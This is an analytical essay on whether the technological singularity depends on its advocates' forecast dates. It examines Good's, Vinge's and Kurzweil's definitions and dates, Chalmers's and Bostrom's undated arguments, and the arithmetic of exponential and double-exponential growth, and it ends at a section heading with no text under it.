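# Does the technological singularity depend on its advocates' timeline?

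## The singularity, accelerating returns and the dates attached to them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change so fast and so deep that human affairs could not continue as before. Most people who expect it think machines more intelligent than humans will cause it. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or the usual rules fail. The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied it to technology. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the term in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used it in the title of his 2005 book, *The Singularity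 Is Near*.

Advocates usually attach a year to the singularity. Kurzweil's is 2045. Vinge expected the decisive step by 2030, and the British statistician I. J. Good, whose writings of the 1960s supplied much of the reasoning, thought it would probably come before the end of the twentieth century. These years are hard to compare, partly because the three men defined the event differently.

### Three senses of the word

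Kurzweil defines the singularity by the speed of technological change. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes this change as "so rapid and so profound that it represents a rupture" in human history. Kurzweil asks the reader to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, so that one year of their work equals a millennium. They would use some of that time to make themselves more intelligent still, and once they thought a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. In his view, the rupture exists only for onlookers who have not changed. He expects people to merge with their machines and keep up, and he thinks people today can already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

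Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, described it as a point past which people must discard their models of the world. In *Wired* in 1995, he said things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point" (archived by Elon University). He thought the singularity would be caused by the creation of an intelligence greater than the human one, and he saw four routes to it: computers, large networks together with their users, very close links between person and machine, and biological improvement of the brain. The nearest precedent he could find was the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can try things out in their heads, thousands of times faster, and Vinge expected the next step to be as large.

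Vinge thought a singularity required superhuman intellect, and that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He read von Neumann as talking about ordinary progress. Vinge's singularity also did not require anything to become infinite. In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) pointed out that a singularity in mathematics can simply be a place where some regularity is lost.

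Good's version of the singularity is the intelligence explosion. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it stays docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge later quoted this argument in full.

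Good had held the idea for some years. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline on the forum Less Wrong, finds the "explosion" already in a paper Good wrote in 1959. Good (1962) described more fully how it might happen in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Moving from the lizard to an ordinary human baby would then cost many times more, but moving from that baby to the infant Newton would add only a small percentage. People could educate the resulting machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Good expected science to develop explosively at that stage, meaning far faster than it ever had before.

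The three ideas overlap, and writers switch between them, but each could occur without the others. Technology could keep accelerating for a long time through the work of millions of people using ordinary tools, with no machine that redesigns itself. An intelligence explosion could begin in a decade of slow progress if one laboratory found the right design. A civilisation could become unpredictable because a new kind of mind had appeared in it, even if that mind worked slowly. The difference also affects the dates, because a writer who means acceleration can estimate the year from a trend line, while Good's argument starts only when somebody has built the first ultraintelligent machine and includes no trend for predicting when that will happen.

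### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his trend line on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, technology speeds up its own progress, so its power grows at least exponentially. He presents this as a property of any evolutionary process and treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution.

Positive feedback drives accelerating returns. People use the products of one stage to make the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. People also invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which increases the growth rate itself.

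Kurzweil calls a method of solving a problem a paradigm, and his standard example is the shrinking of transistors on a chip. Progress within a paradigm follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then leveling off as the method nears its limit. In Kurzweil's account, Moore's law, the observation that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip about every two years, is one of these S-curves, and he expected it to end by 2019. The larger trend continues because engineers replace the exhausted method with a new one that has more room to improve, and the successive S-curves together form a longer exponential.

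Computing is his best case. He counts five paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 United States census, the relay machines of the wartime codebreakers, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. When he plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines from across the twentieth century, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. The line on his logarithmic graph therefore curved upwards, whereas steady exponential growth would have made it straight.

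He extends the claim to history as a whole by looking at the gaps between milestones. The first cells took billions of years to evolve and the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions. The first tools took tens of thousands of years; by AD 1000 a major change of method needed only a century or two, and by 2001 a few years. From this Kurzweil concludes that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (A fixed ten-year doubling would give roughly 15,000. His figure is higher because he thinks the doubling itself is getting faster.)

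The evidence from computing is stronger than the evidence from milestones, because engineers can measure calculations per second per dollar, while "progress" has no unit and a list of milestones depends on who draws it up. People remember recent inventions in more detail than remote ones, which by itself would crowd the milestones towards the present. The joining of the S-curves is also an induction from a small sample. Kurzweil says that a new paradigm has taken over at least four times in computing. That is a respectable record, but one method running out doesn't guarantee that another will be ready to replace it without a gap.

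Kurzweil anticipates the objection that every exponential trend exhausts its resources, as rabbits do when they breed on a new continent until the food is gone. He replies that an evolutionary process is different because it draws on its own accumulated order and the variety of its surroundings, both of which he regards as relatively unbounded. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but in his models that limit starts to matter only in a couple of centuries, well after the dates he gives for the singularity.

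He also accepts that computing power on the scale of the brain is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for intelligence, because somebody still has to supply the software. In 2001 he favoured copying the brain's design from increasingly fine scans, and he expected scanning robots the size of blood cells to become practical around 2030. His forecast therefore depended on progress in both hardware and software, but the well-measured trend in computer prices covered only the hardware.

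### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

People often call any alarmingly fast growth "exponential", but this section needs separate names for three kinds of growth because they have very different implications for dates. A savings account can illustrate all three.

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage every year, so it always takes the same time to double. In double-exponential growth, the percentage itself rises exponentially over time, regardless of the quantity's size. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity gets larger, as if a bank paid a higher interest rate on larger balances.

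The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first grow by 2 per cent a year. The first keeps growing at that rate. The second's growth rate doubles every 20 years, and the third's rises in proportion to the quantity itself.

| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 13 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 15 | no finite value |
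| 100 | 7.4 | about 59 million | no value |

In the hyperbolic column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25. Infinitely many of these intervals fit into 50 years, so the formula reaches infinity at year 50, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula stops describing the world at that date. The growth need not look unusual until shortly before then. In year 40 the double-exponential quantity is still larger, and someone with only the first 40 years of data could easily pick the wrong curve.

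Kurzweil claims that computing grows double-exponentially, and he explicitly says that growth rates remain finite. His singularity is the "nearly vertical phase" of the curve as seen from today. But an exponential curve has no special point where it turns vertical, and changing the graph's scale moves the apparent bend to another year. To get a date from such a curve, someone has to choose the level of capability that counts as the singularity. A hyperbolic formula needs no such choice because it goes to infinity at a specific date.

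### The dates

In 1962, Good gave his first date, 1978, as a guess "for what it is worth". He said his expectations might be wrong and machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought a ceiling unlikely. By 1965 he had replaced the year with a probability, writing that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he repeated the argument with a horizon of a few decades.

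Vinge based his date mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He first wrote that superhuman intelligence would come within thirty years, then noted the writer Charles Platt's remark that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. Because a forecast of "thirty years from now" can be pushed back indefinitely, Vinge named specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk at a conference on artificial intelligence, Vinge (2010) told friends who asked that the schedule still stood. He never treated the event as certain. In 2005 he had called it "not at all a sure thing", but the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe.

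Kurzweil also began with hardware. In 2001 he estimated the capacity of a human brain at 20 million billion calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing around 2023, and the capacity of ten billion brains, roughly the whole human race, around 2049. His best-known dates, from *The Singularity Is Near*, are 2029 for human-level artificial intelligence and 2045 for the singularity. He stood by both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

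| Advocate | Born | Stated in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1916 | 1962 | Machines that design better machines | 1978 |
| Good | 1916 | 1965 | First ultraintelligent machine | Probably before the end of the twentieth century |
| Vinge | 1944 | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2001 | Computing power of one brain for $1,000 | About 2023 |
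| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2005 | Human-level artificial intelligence | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 |

The forecasts differ in the events they predict as well as in their dates. Good and Vinge predicted when a machine, or some other mind, would surpass people. Kurzweil predicts when a machine will equal them, and places the singularity sixteen years later, when he expects change to be fast enough to deserve the name. Vinge expected the human era to end "shortly after" the first superhuman intelligence. If human-level machines arrived in 2029 and superhuman ones in 2030, Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts for machines would both be correct, but the two men could still disagree by a decade or more about when the singularity happened.

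Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which would take perhaps less than 100 hours, from a soft one, which would last years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. Something like that dispute has begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way, though he described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in October 2026 that it had begun that year. Such claims are hard to refute as long as "singularity" can mean fast change with no agreed threshold.

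All three advocates chose dates they could hope to see. Good would have been 84 at the end of 2000 and Vinge 86 at the end of 2030, and Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045 if he lives. That coincidence has made the dates an obvious target, but the argument for a singularity may not depend on them. Technology might keep accelerating, only more slowly than these men thought, or from a lower starting point, or towards a threshold much further up the curve. The singularity might then come in 2150, long after everyone who predicted it had died.

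## Whether it will happen and when it will happen are separate claims

A believer who is told that 2045 is too early can reply that the singularity does not depend on anyone's timeline. This can mean three things: that the advocates' hopes do not affect what happens, that the advocates could be moderately wrong about the year and still be right about the event, or that the singularity will happen eventually, however long it takes.

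### Hopes, errors and eventual arrival

Hopes obviously have no direct effect on whether or when a singularity happens. Kurzweil's wish to be alive in 2045 does not make chips cheaper, and chips will not stop getting cheaper if he dies first. (A confident date may attract investors whose money could bring the event forward, but then the cause is the money, not the hope.) This point is a fair answer to critics who reject the singularity merely because its advocates want it so much. It gives no reason to expect a singularity, though, because hopes have just as little effect on events that never happen.

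When a forecaster underestimates the capability needed for a singularity, the growth curve determines how late the singularity comes, or whether it comes at all. Suppose the forecaster sets the threshold a thousand times too low, so that capability has to double about ten more times. The singularity comes about ten years late if capability doubles every year, and about two centuries late if it doubles every twenty years. If growth levels off below the true threshold, the singularity never comes.

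The claim that the singularity will eventually happen rests on three premises, none of which requires a date. Growth must continue, it must be able to reach the threshold, and nothing must permanently stop development. The second premise doesn't follow from the first, because a quantity can rise every year and still never pass a given level.

In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, the writer Sam Harris argues that people will eventually face something more intelligent than themselves. He assumes that intelligence does not have to run on biological material and that people will keep making progress, and he says that he is not assuming Moore's law. Both assumptions are plausible, but the second includes the premises that nothing stops the work and that continued progress is enough to reach the threshold.

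### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the clearest argument that does without a near date. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the word for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" in his sense is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In slightly simplified wording, his argument runs:

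1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. "Before too long" is the sum of the three periods, so it also means within centuries, perhaps with an extra century added.

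Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will become able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would then count as AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined an objection to the evolutionary argument in a commentary on the paper. Intelligence might evolve on almost no planets, and intelligent beings would still find themselves on one where it had. Shulman and Bostrom defended the argument, partly by pointing out that intelligence has evolved more than once on Earth, as in octopuses. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to his commentators, Chalmers sympathised with their defence but had enough doubts that he relied mainly on the brain-simulation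 argument.

The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Software that people write or train is probably extendible, since programmers can nearly always improve a program. Brain simulation may not be, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. If simulation came first, AI+ would not arrive until people found another method, although simulated brains on fast hardware could help find one.

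The third premise is Good's recursion, in which every machine designs a better one. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, they would reach superintelligence, taken here as 100 times human intelligence, in 49 generations. That would take about half a century if each generation lasts a year, and almost five centuries if each lasts ten years. The recursion fixes the number of generations but not how long they last. Chalmers notes that his formal version leaves out "soon after", and that restoring it requires another premise, that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

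He also describes a case in which the timing does follow. If a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor twice as fast, the successor needs one calendar year, the next machine six months, and so on, so the whole series fits into four years. The laws of physics would end the process before it reached infinity. But the four years start with the first such machine, whether somebody builds it in 2030 or in 2230.

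The proportionality thesis could be false. Chalmers considers a sequence in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then to 2.5 per cent, and so on. Machines would then improve for ever but never get more than about 21 per cent above where they began. The AI researcher Drew McDermott also objected that shrinking increases reach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as at least a fixed size. That answers the formal objection, but somebody still has to show that steps of that size will always be available. Chalmers also admitted that he had no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible. If the steps do shrink in this way, waiting another thousand years would not make a singularity any more likely.

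"Absent defeaters" is the remaining qualification. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that with the defeaters unspecified, it amounted to saying that something is true unless something proves it untrue. Chalmers answers this in the published paper, where he counts as defeaters only things that prevent intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war would count, but a natural ceiling on intelligence just above the human level would not, so if such a ceiling exists, the argument is wrong. He concedes that some cases, such as a shortage of resources, are hard to place.

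So the complaint fails against the paper, but the conclusion is still conditional. Anyone who claims unconditionally that superintelligence will come must also claim that no defeater will last forever. A war that set technology back by three hundred years could make Chalmers's "within centuries" false without preventing superintelligence from eventually arriving.

### What "within centuries" buys and what it costs

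Chalmers deliberately chose a timescale of centuries, though most advocates spoke of decades. He thought the longer period made the prediction "conservative rather than radical" while keeping it close enough to be interesting. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He distrusted forecasts from hardware trends because he thought software was the main bottleneck.

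The longer period helped Chalmers answer several of the 26 commentaries that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* gathered on his paper. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that existing systems were a very long way from human intelligence. Chalmers replied that this might cast doubt on human-level AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but did little against a claim about centuries. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky thought the brain might be too complex to simulate before long. Chalmers answered by allowing roughly until the end of this century to simulate individual brain cells and their connections well, another century for whatever structure was still missing, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science. With that much time allowed, an opponent who objects that the brain is harder to simulate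 than Kurzweil thinks has to argue that it will take centuries longer.

The economist Robin Hanson thought the loose timeline made the conclusion too weak to matter. In his commentary, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), he agreed that mental capacities would increase vastly within centuries, but said this followed from extrapolating historical trends and didn't need Chalmers's more specific reasoning. One of his trends was the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored "the crucial temporal element". At three points a decade, scores would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive now, but not minds as far beyond today's cleverest people as those people are beyond mice. Chalmers allowed that the Flynn effect might get even that far given enough time.

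That concession matters for anyone who wants to drop the date. If a slow rise in test scores over many thousands of years could count as the singularity, the claim would be easy to defend but of little interest. The word implies fast change, so anyone making an undated claim can leave open when the change begins but has to say something about how long it lasts. Chalmers does this with "soon after", which limits the gap between human-level and superintelligent machines to decades, whatever century it begins in.

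In *When Is "Soon"?*, a later blog post, Hanson argued that calling something soon is usually not enough, and that one should say which other process it will outrun. Someone with cancer cares whether the disease moves faster than the search for a cure. The patient might not mind if the cancer went ten times faster than expected, provided that everything else went a hundred times faster. Hanson suggested that the next 300 years could similarly bring as much change as the last 100,000 without any generation losing control to the next, as long as neighbouring generations stayed roughly equal in power. Similar events would happen, only closer together. He thought the enormous difference in power that worried Chalmers made sense if a single machine suddenly outgrew everything around it, but much less sense if all of civilisation sped up together.

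Hanson is right that a number of years doesn't settle how disruptive a change will be. A change "within decades" could be a rupture if people and their institutions stay much as they are, or fast but manageable if they speed up too. His point weakens the link between Chalmers's conclusion and the singularity as most people understand it, in which human affairs cannot continue as before, but it doesn't show that superintelligence will not arrive.

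In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz takes Chalmers's time frame of "within centuries" to mean that superintelligence will not arrive in the lifetime of anyone alive today, unless people come to live much longer. This reading is too strong, because "within centuries" sets an outer limit, and a singularity next year would satisfy it. But Chalmers's premises could all be true even if superintelligence arrived after everyone now alive had died. Kurzweil's critics and supporters often discuss the singularity as if it had to happen in their lifetimes, which Chalmers's argument does not require.

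Prinz also argued that the singularity might already have happened, because if superintelligent beings are likely to exist and to simulate worlds, we may well be living in a simulation. He expected our creators to destroy us before we became a threat to them, and added that people might destroy themselves first by more ordinary means, such as disease or weapons. Chalmers replied that perhaps people would destroy themselves, and that he was happy with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

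### The technological completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, makes a broader claim with no deadline. His technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts do not "effectively cease". If superintelligent machines are possible, the ability to build them is presumably among these capabilities.

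The reasoning is that research priorities change the order in which capabilities arrive but do not decide which ones arrive in the end. If people neglect one line of work, they may reach the same capability by an indirect route. Or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom also explains why someone might be surer of the distant future than of the near one. It may be hard to say where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, and easy to say that she will have reached her destination after five. (The comparison assumes that a road leads there, which is what a sceptic about superintelligence might deny.)

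He asks people who doubt that radical technologies will arrive whether they doubt the technology or only the timescale. Do they think it won't exist in 50 years, in 200, or in 10,000? He thinks that if a technology is difficult because it takes a great many feasible steps, the difficulty shows that it will arrive late but gives no reason to think it never will. He allows that one kind of difficulty could last, where a system is so complex and intolerant of errors that nobody could build it by trial and error or by testing its parts separately.

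Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to achieve that no amount of effort would be enough. Or people might be able to develop the necessary technology but never do it, even though science as a whole continues.

The phrase "effectively cease" refers to the whole scientific and technological enterprise. If governments banned machines more intelligent than people but left all other research alone, development efforts would not have ceased, so the exception would not apply. If the ban then held for ever and no other route led to the same capability, the conjecture would be false. Someone who accepts the conjecture therefore has to believe that every such ban would eventually fail, perhaps because progress elsewhere would make the forbidden machine cheap enough for a few people to build in secret. That may be right, but it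 is a prediction about governments as much as about technology, so physics cannot settle it.

The word "effectively" is also vague. A dark age of five hundred years would presumably not count as the end of development if research resumed afterwards. The answer is less clear for a society that keeps a handful of laboratories open for thousands of years, or one whose researchers work as hard as ever but find less each decade. If a defender of the conjecture responded to every failure by saying that development had effectively ceased, no failure could count against it. Counting only total abandonment would make the conjecture bolder and easier to refute. *Technological completion conjecture*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives a looser version. It leaves out "effectively" and extends the claim from important basic capabilities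 to all possible ones. Under that version, a single surviving laboratory might meet the condition that development continues, and for the conjecture to hold, people would still have to obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, including those nobody wants.

The condition that research continues also has to hold for as long as the work takes, whether that is another 200 years or 10,000. The conjecture doesn't include an estimate of how likely research is to last that long. Although the conjecture has no date in it, anyone who uses it to predict that the singularity will actually happen has to consider when, because a later arrival leaves more time for a catastrophe or a lasting ban to come first.

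Even if the condition holds, the conjecture does not imply that a singularity will happen. Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability does not mean that people will use it in a particular way, or use it at all. A civilisation could know how to build a superintelligent machine and decide not to. Chalmers allows for the same decision with his qualification "absent defeaters", and he thought that the most likely defeaters were motivational. Both men therefore argue mainly about what people or their machines will be able to do, and allowing more time only partly settles whether they will do it.

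### What a refuted date leaves standing

The claim that a singularity will happen by 2045 implies that one will happen at some time, but the reverse is not true. Evidence that refutes the 2045 claim therefore need not count against the claim that a singularity will eventually happen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the intelligence explosion, provides an example. In 1996 he predicted a singularity by 2021, and Chalmers lists this among the forecasts that relied on extending hardware trends. Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete and stopped endorsing both the estimate and the argument from hardware. No superintelligence had appeared by the end of 2021, so the dated claim was false. But none of Chalmers's three premises mentions 2021 or the price of computing. Somebody who accepted them in 2020 could accept them in 2022 without changing a word, though a missed date may still be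 a reason to trust a forecaster's methods less. (Whether any observation could refute a claim with no date is a harder problem.)

Evidence that the singularity will happen eventually doesn't support a particular date, at least not in the way advocates need. The brain was as much a machine in 1900 as it is now. If that fact shows that people can eventually build an intelligent machine, it showed the same thing in 1900, when nobody had an electronic computer. The fact that evolution produced human intelligence doesn't indicate a date either. Both facts count against the view that machine intelligence is impossible, but neither makes 2045 more likely than 2145.

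Arguments that human-level machines are possible can indirectly raise the probability that the singularity will happen by a given date. Suppose someone gives the singularity a 50 per cent chance of ever happening and a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2045. After hearing a new argument that human-level machines are possible, they raise the first figure to 90 per cent. If they spread the chance over the years in the same proportions as before, the figure for 2045 rises to 18 per cent. The increase comes entirely from ruling out some of the ways the singularity might never happen. They have learned nothing about when it would happen, and would need evidence about speed to reach Kurzweil's confidence.

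Kurzweil tends to present the two claims together. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on his ideas, describes him as treating the singularity as inevitable and giving the years 2029 and 2045. Readers can easily let each claim lend credibility to the other, so that the general case for intelligent machines seems to support the year, and the precise year makes the general case look like engineering. Unlike the claim that a brain is a physical system, his price trends for computing are evidence about timing, whatever their weaknesses.

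Chalmers and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber agreed that an intelligence explosion was a serious possibility but were far apart on when it might happen. Schmidhuber told Chalmers that the abstract discussion should stop because AI research was nearly there, and he offered his own designs for self-improving programs, called Gödel machines, as the way to bring the explosion about. Chalmers, who had just defended the possibility in a long paper, replied that he would like to see evidence that a working version was likely within the next century.

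## How errors move the date on an exponential curve

The apparent bend, or knee, in an exponential curve moves with the scale of the graph. Kurzweil has nonetheless written that "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive". *Singularity is near* (2005), a blog post that quotes the passage, answers that the knee will always appear near the right-hand edge of the graph, so it will always seem recent.

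If a quantity doubles every year, ten more years bring ten more doublings, so its curve for the 2030s is its curve for the 2020s with every value multiplied by 1,024. The two graphs look identical if the vertical axis for the 2030s uses a scale 1,024 times larger.

The writer Kevin Kelly drew a harsher conclusion in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in his online book *The Technium*. He argued that the singularity would appear to arrive in whatever year someone drew Kurzweil's graph, whether 1800 or 3006. Kelly called the singularity a phantom that appears whenever people look back on exponential growth.

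Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but said that growth becomes explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". His example was the internet, whose predecessor, the Arpanet, interested only a few thousand scientists when it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and this growth changed the world even though the curve had the same shape.

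That is a good answer to Kelly, because a level can matter even when the shape of the curve does not, but somebody still has to choose the level on other grounds. The same is true of double-exponential growth, where the doubling time shortens and one stretch of the curve therefore differs from another. A forecaster still has to say which level or doubling time counts as the singularity.

### The waiting time

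Suppose capability doubles every D years and still has to grow by a factor of K to reach the threshold. After n doublings it has grown by a factor of 2^n, so it needs log₂(K) doublings, and the waiting time T is

T = D × log₂(K)

The number of doublings left before the threshold depends on K, the threshold divided by today's level. Growing by a factor of 1,000 takes about ten doublings, a factor of a million takes about twenty, and a factor of a billion takes about thirty. A forecaster who sets the threshold 1,000 times too low leaves out about ten doublings, and so does one who thinks today's machines are 1,000 times better than they are, so both get the date wrong by the same amount.

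The table gives the extra wait for errors of different sizes. I chose doubling times of one year, which Kurzweil reported in 2001, and 2.5 years, the middle of the range many later analysts found.

| Threshold too low by a factor of | Extra doublings | Delay if D is 1 year | Delay if D is 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 years | 25 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 20 years | 50 years |

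Kurzweil relied on this property in 2001. He admitted that his figure for the brain's capacity might be wrong, but said that errors of "orders of magnitude" would move his dates by only "a relatively small number of years". By 2006 he had four estimates, ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he used the highest. That range is a factor of 100, or between six and seven doublings. The error could also make the date earlier, since the threshold is lower if the brain needs less computing than he assumed.

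He was right about thresholds, at least while computing doubles every year. The logarithm shrinks an error in K, but the wait is proportional to D. Thirty doublings take 30 years at one year each and 75 years at 2.5 years each. An error of a factor of 1,000 in estimating the brain's computing power can move the date by ten years, while an error of a factor of 2.5 in the doubling time can move it by 45.

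Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on about thirty doublings in computing power per dollar. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation from his 2005 book. He projected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all living human brains together. He placed the singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

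*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on the book's twentieth anniversary, points out that Kurzweil never explains why he chose a billion rather than a million or a trillion. At one doubling a year, a million would move the date ten years earlier and a trillion ten years later. AI Impacts also could not see why the events of the mid-2040s would disrupt human affairs when those of the early 2030s would not.

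AI Impacts also noticed that he compares one year's production of computers with all existing brains, when he should count all existing computers. This mistake is small because, if production doubles every year, all the computers ever made have about twice the capacity of the latest year's output. Correcting it therefore changes his figure by about one doubling.

The rate matters much more. To get from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, price-performance (the computing power a fixed sum buys) would have to double every five or six months. If it doubled every year from 2032, it would reach 10²⁶ in about 2062, and if it doubled every 2.5 years, in about 2107.

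### Kurzweil's 2001 model

Kurzweil did not simply assume a doubling time. In 2001 he published a small mathematical model of why computing should speed up. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to V because they use computers to design computers. The growth of W is then proportional to W itself:

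dW/dt = a × W

The solution is an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. (As he printed the model, knowledge starts from zero and would stay there for ever, so it also needs some knowledge to begin with.)

His data showed the doubling time getting shorter, so he added N, the amount that people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially at a rate g. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V, and the equation becomes

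dW/dt = a × e^(gt) × W

The percentage growth rate of W is a × e^(gt), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is

W = W₀ × exp[(a/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)]

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. This is double-exponential growth, as Kurzweil claimed, but it is not the solution that he printed. His reads

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

where the four terms beginning with C are constants. A power of a power multiplies the exponents, so this expression is Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), the exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises in a straight line, not exponentially.

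The slip hardly affects his dates, because he took them from a separate formula that he had fitted to twentieth-century machines, and that formula really is double-exponential:

Calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

A t-squared curve with the same level, growth rate and acceleration in 2000 would reach the capacity of the human race only about two years later than this one.

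In the corrected solution, the doubling time gets shorter only as long as people keep increasing their spending on computers exponentially. If spending stops growing, g is zero and the model goes back to an ordinary exponential. The model also assumes that new knowledge never becomes harder to find. Kurzweil called his link between V and W conservative, since innovations multiply one another's effects. If V rose more than in proportion to W, the equation's solution would go to infinity at a finite date.

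| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000, from the fitted formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.9 years |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 years |

The formula reproduces his forecasts of one brain for $1,000 around 2023 and the human race for $1,000 around 2049. It also reproduces his forecasts of one brain for a cent around 2037 and the human race for a cent around 2059. Around 2023, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by three years, and a thousandfold error moves it by between eight and nine. His remark about a small number of years is correct within the model because computing power in the formula already doubles in less than a year.

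### The model against measured prices

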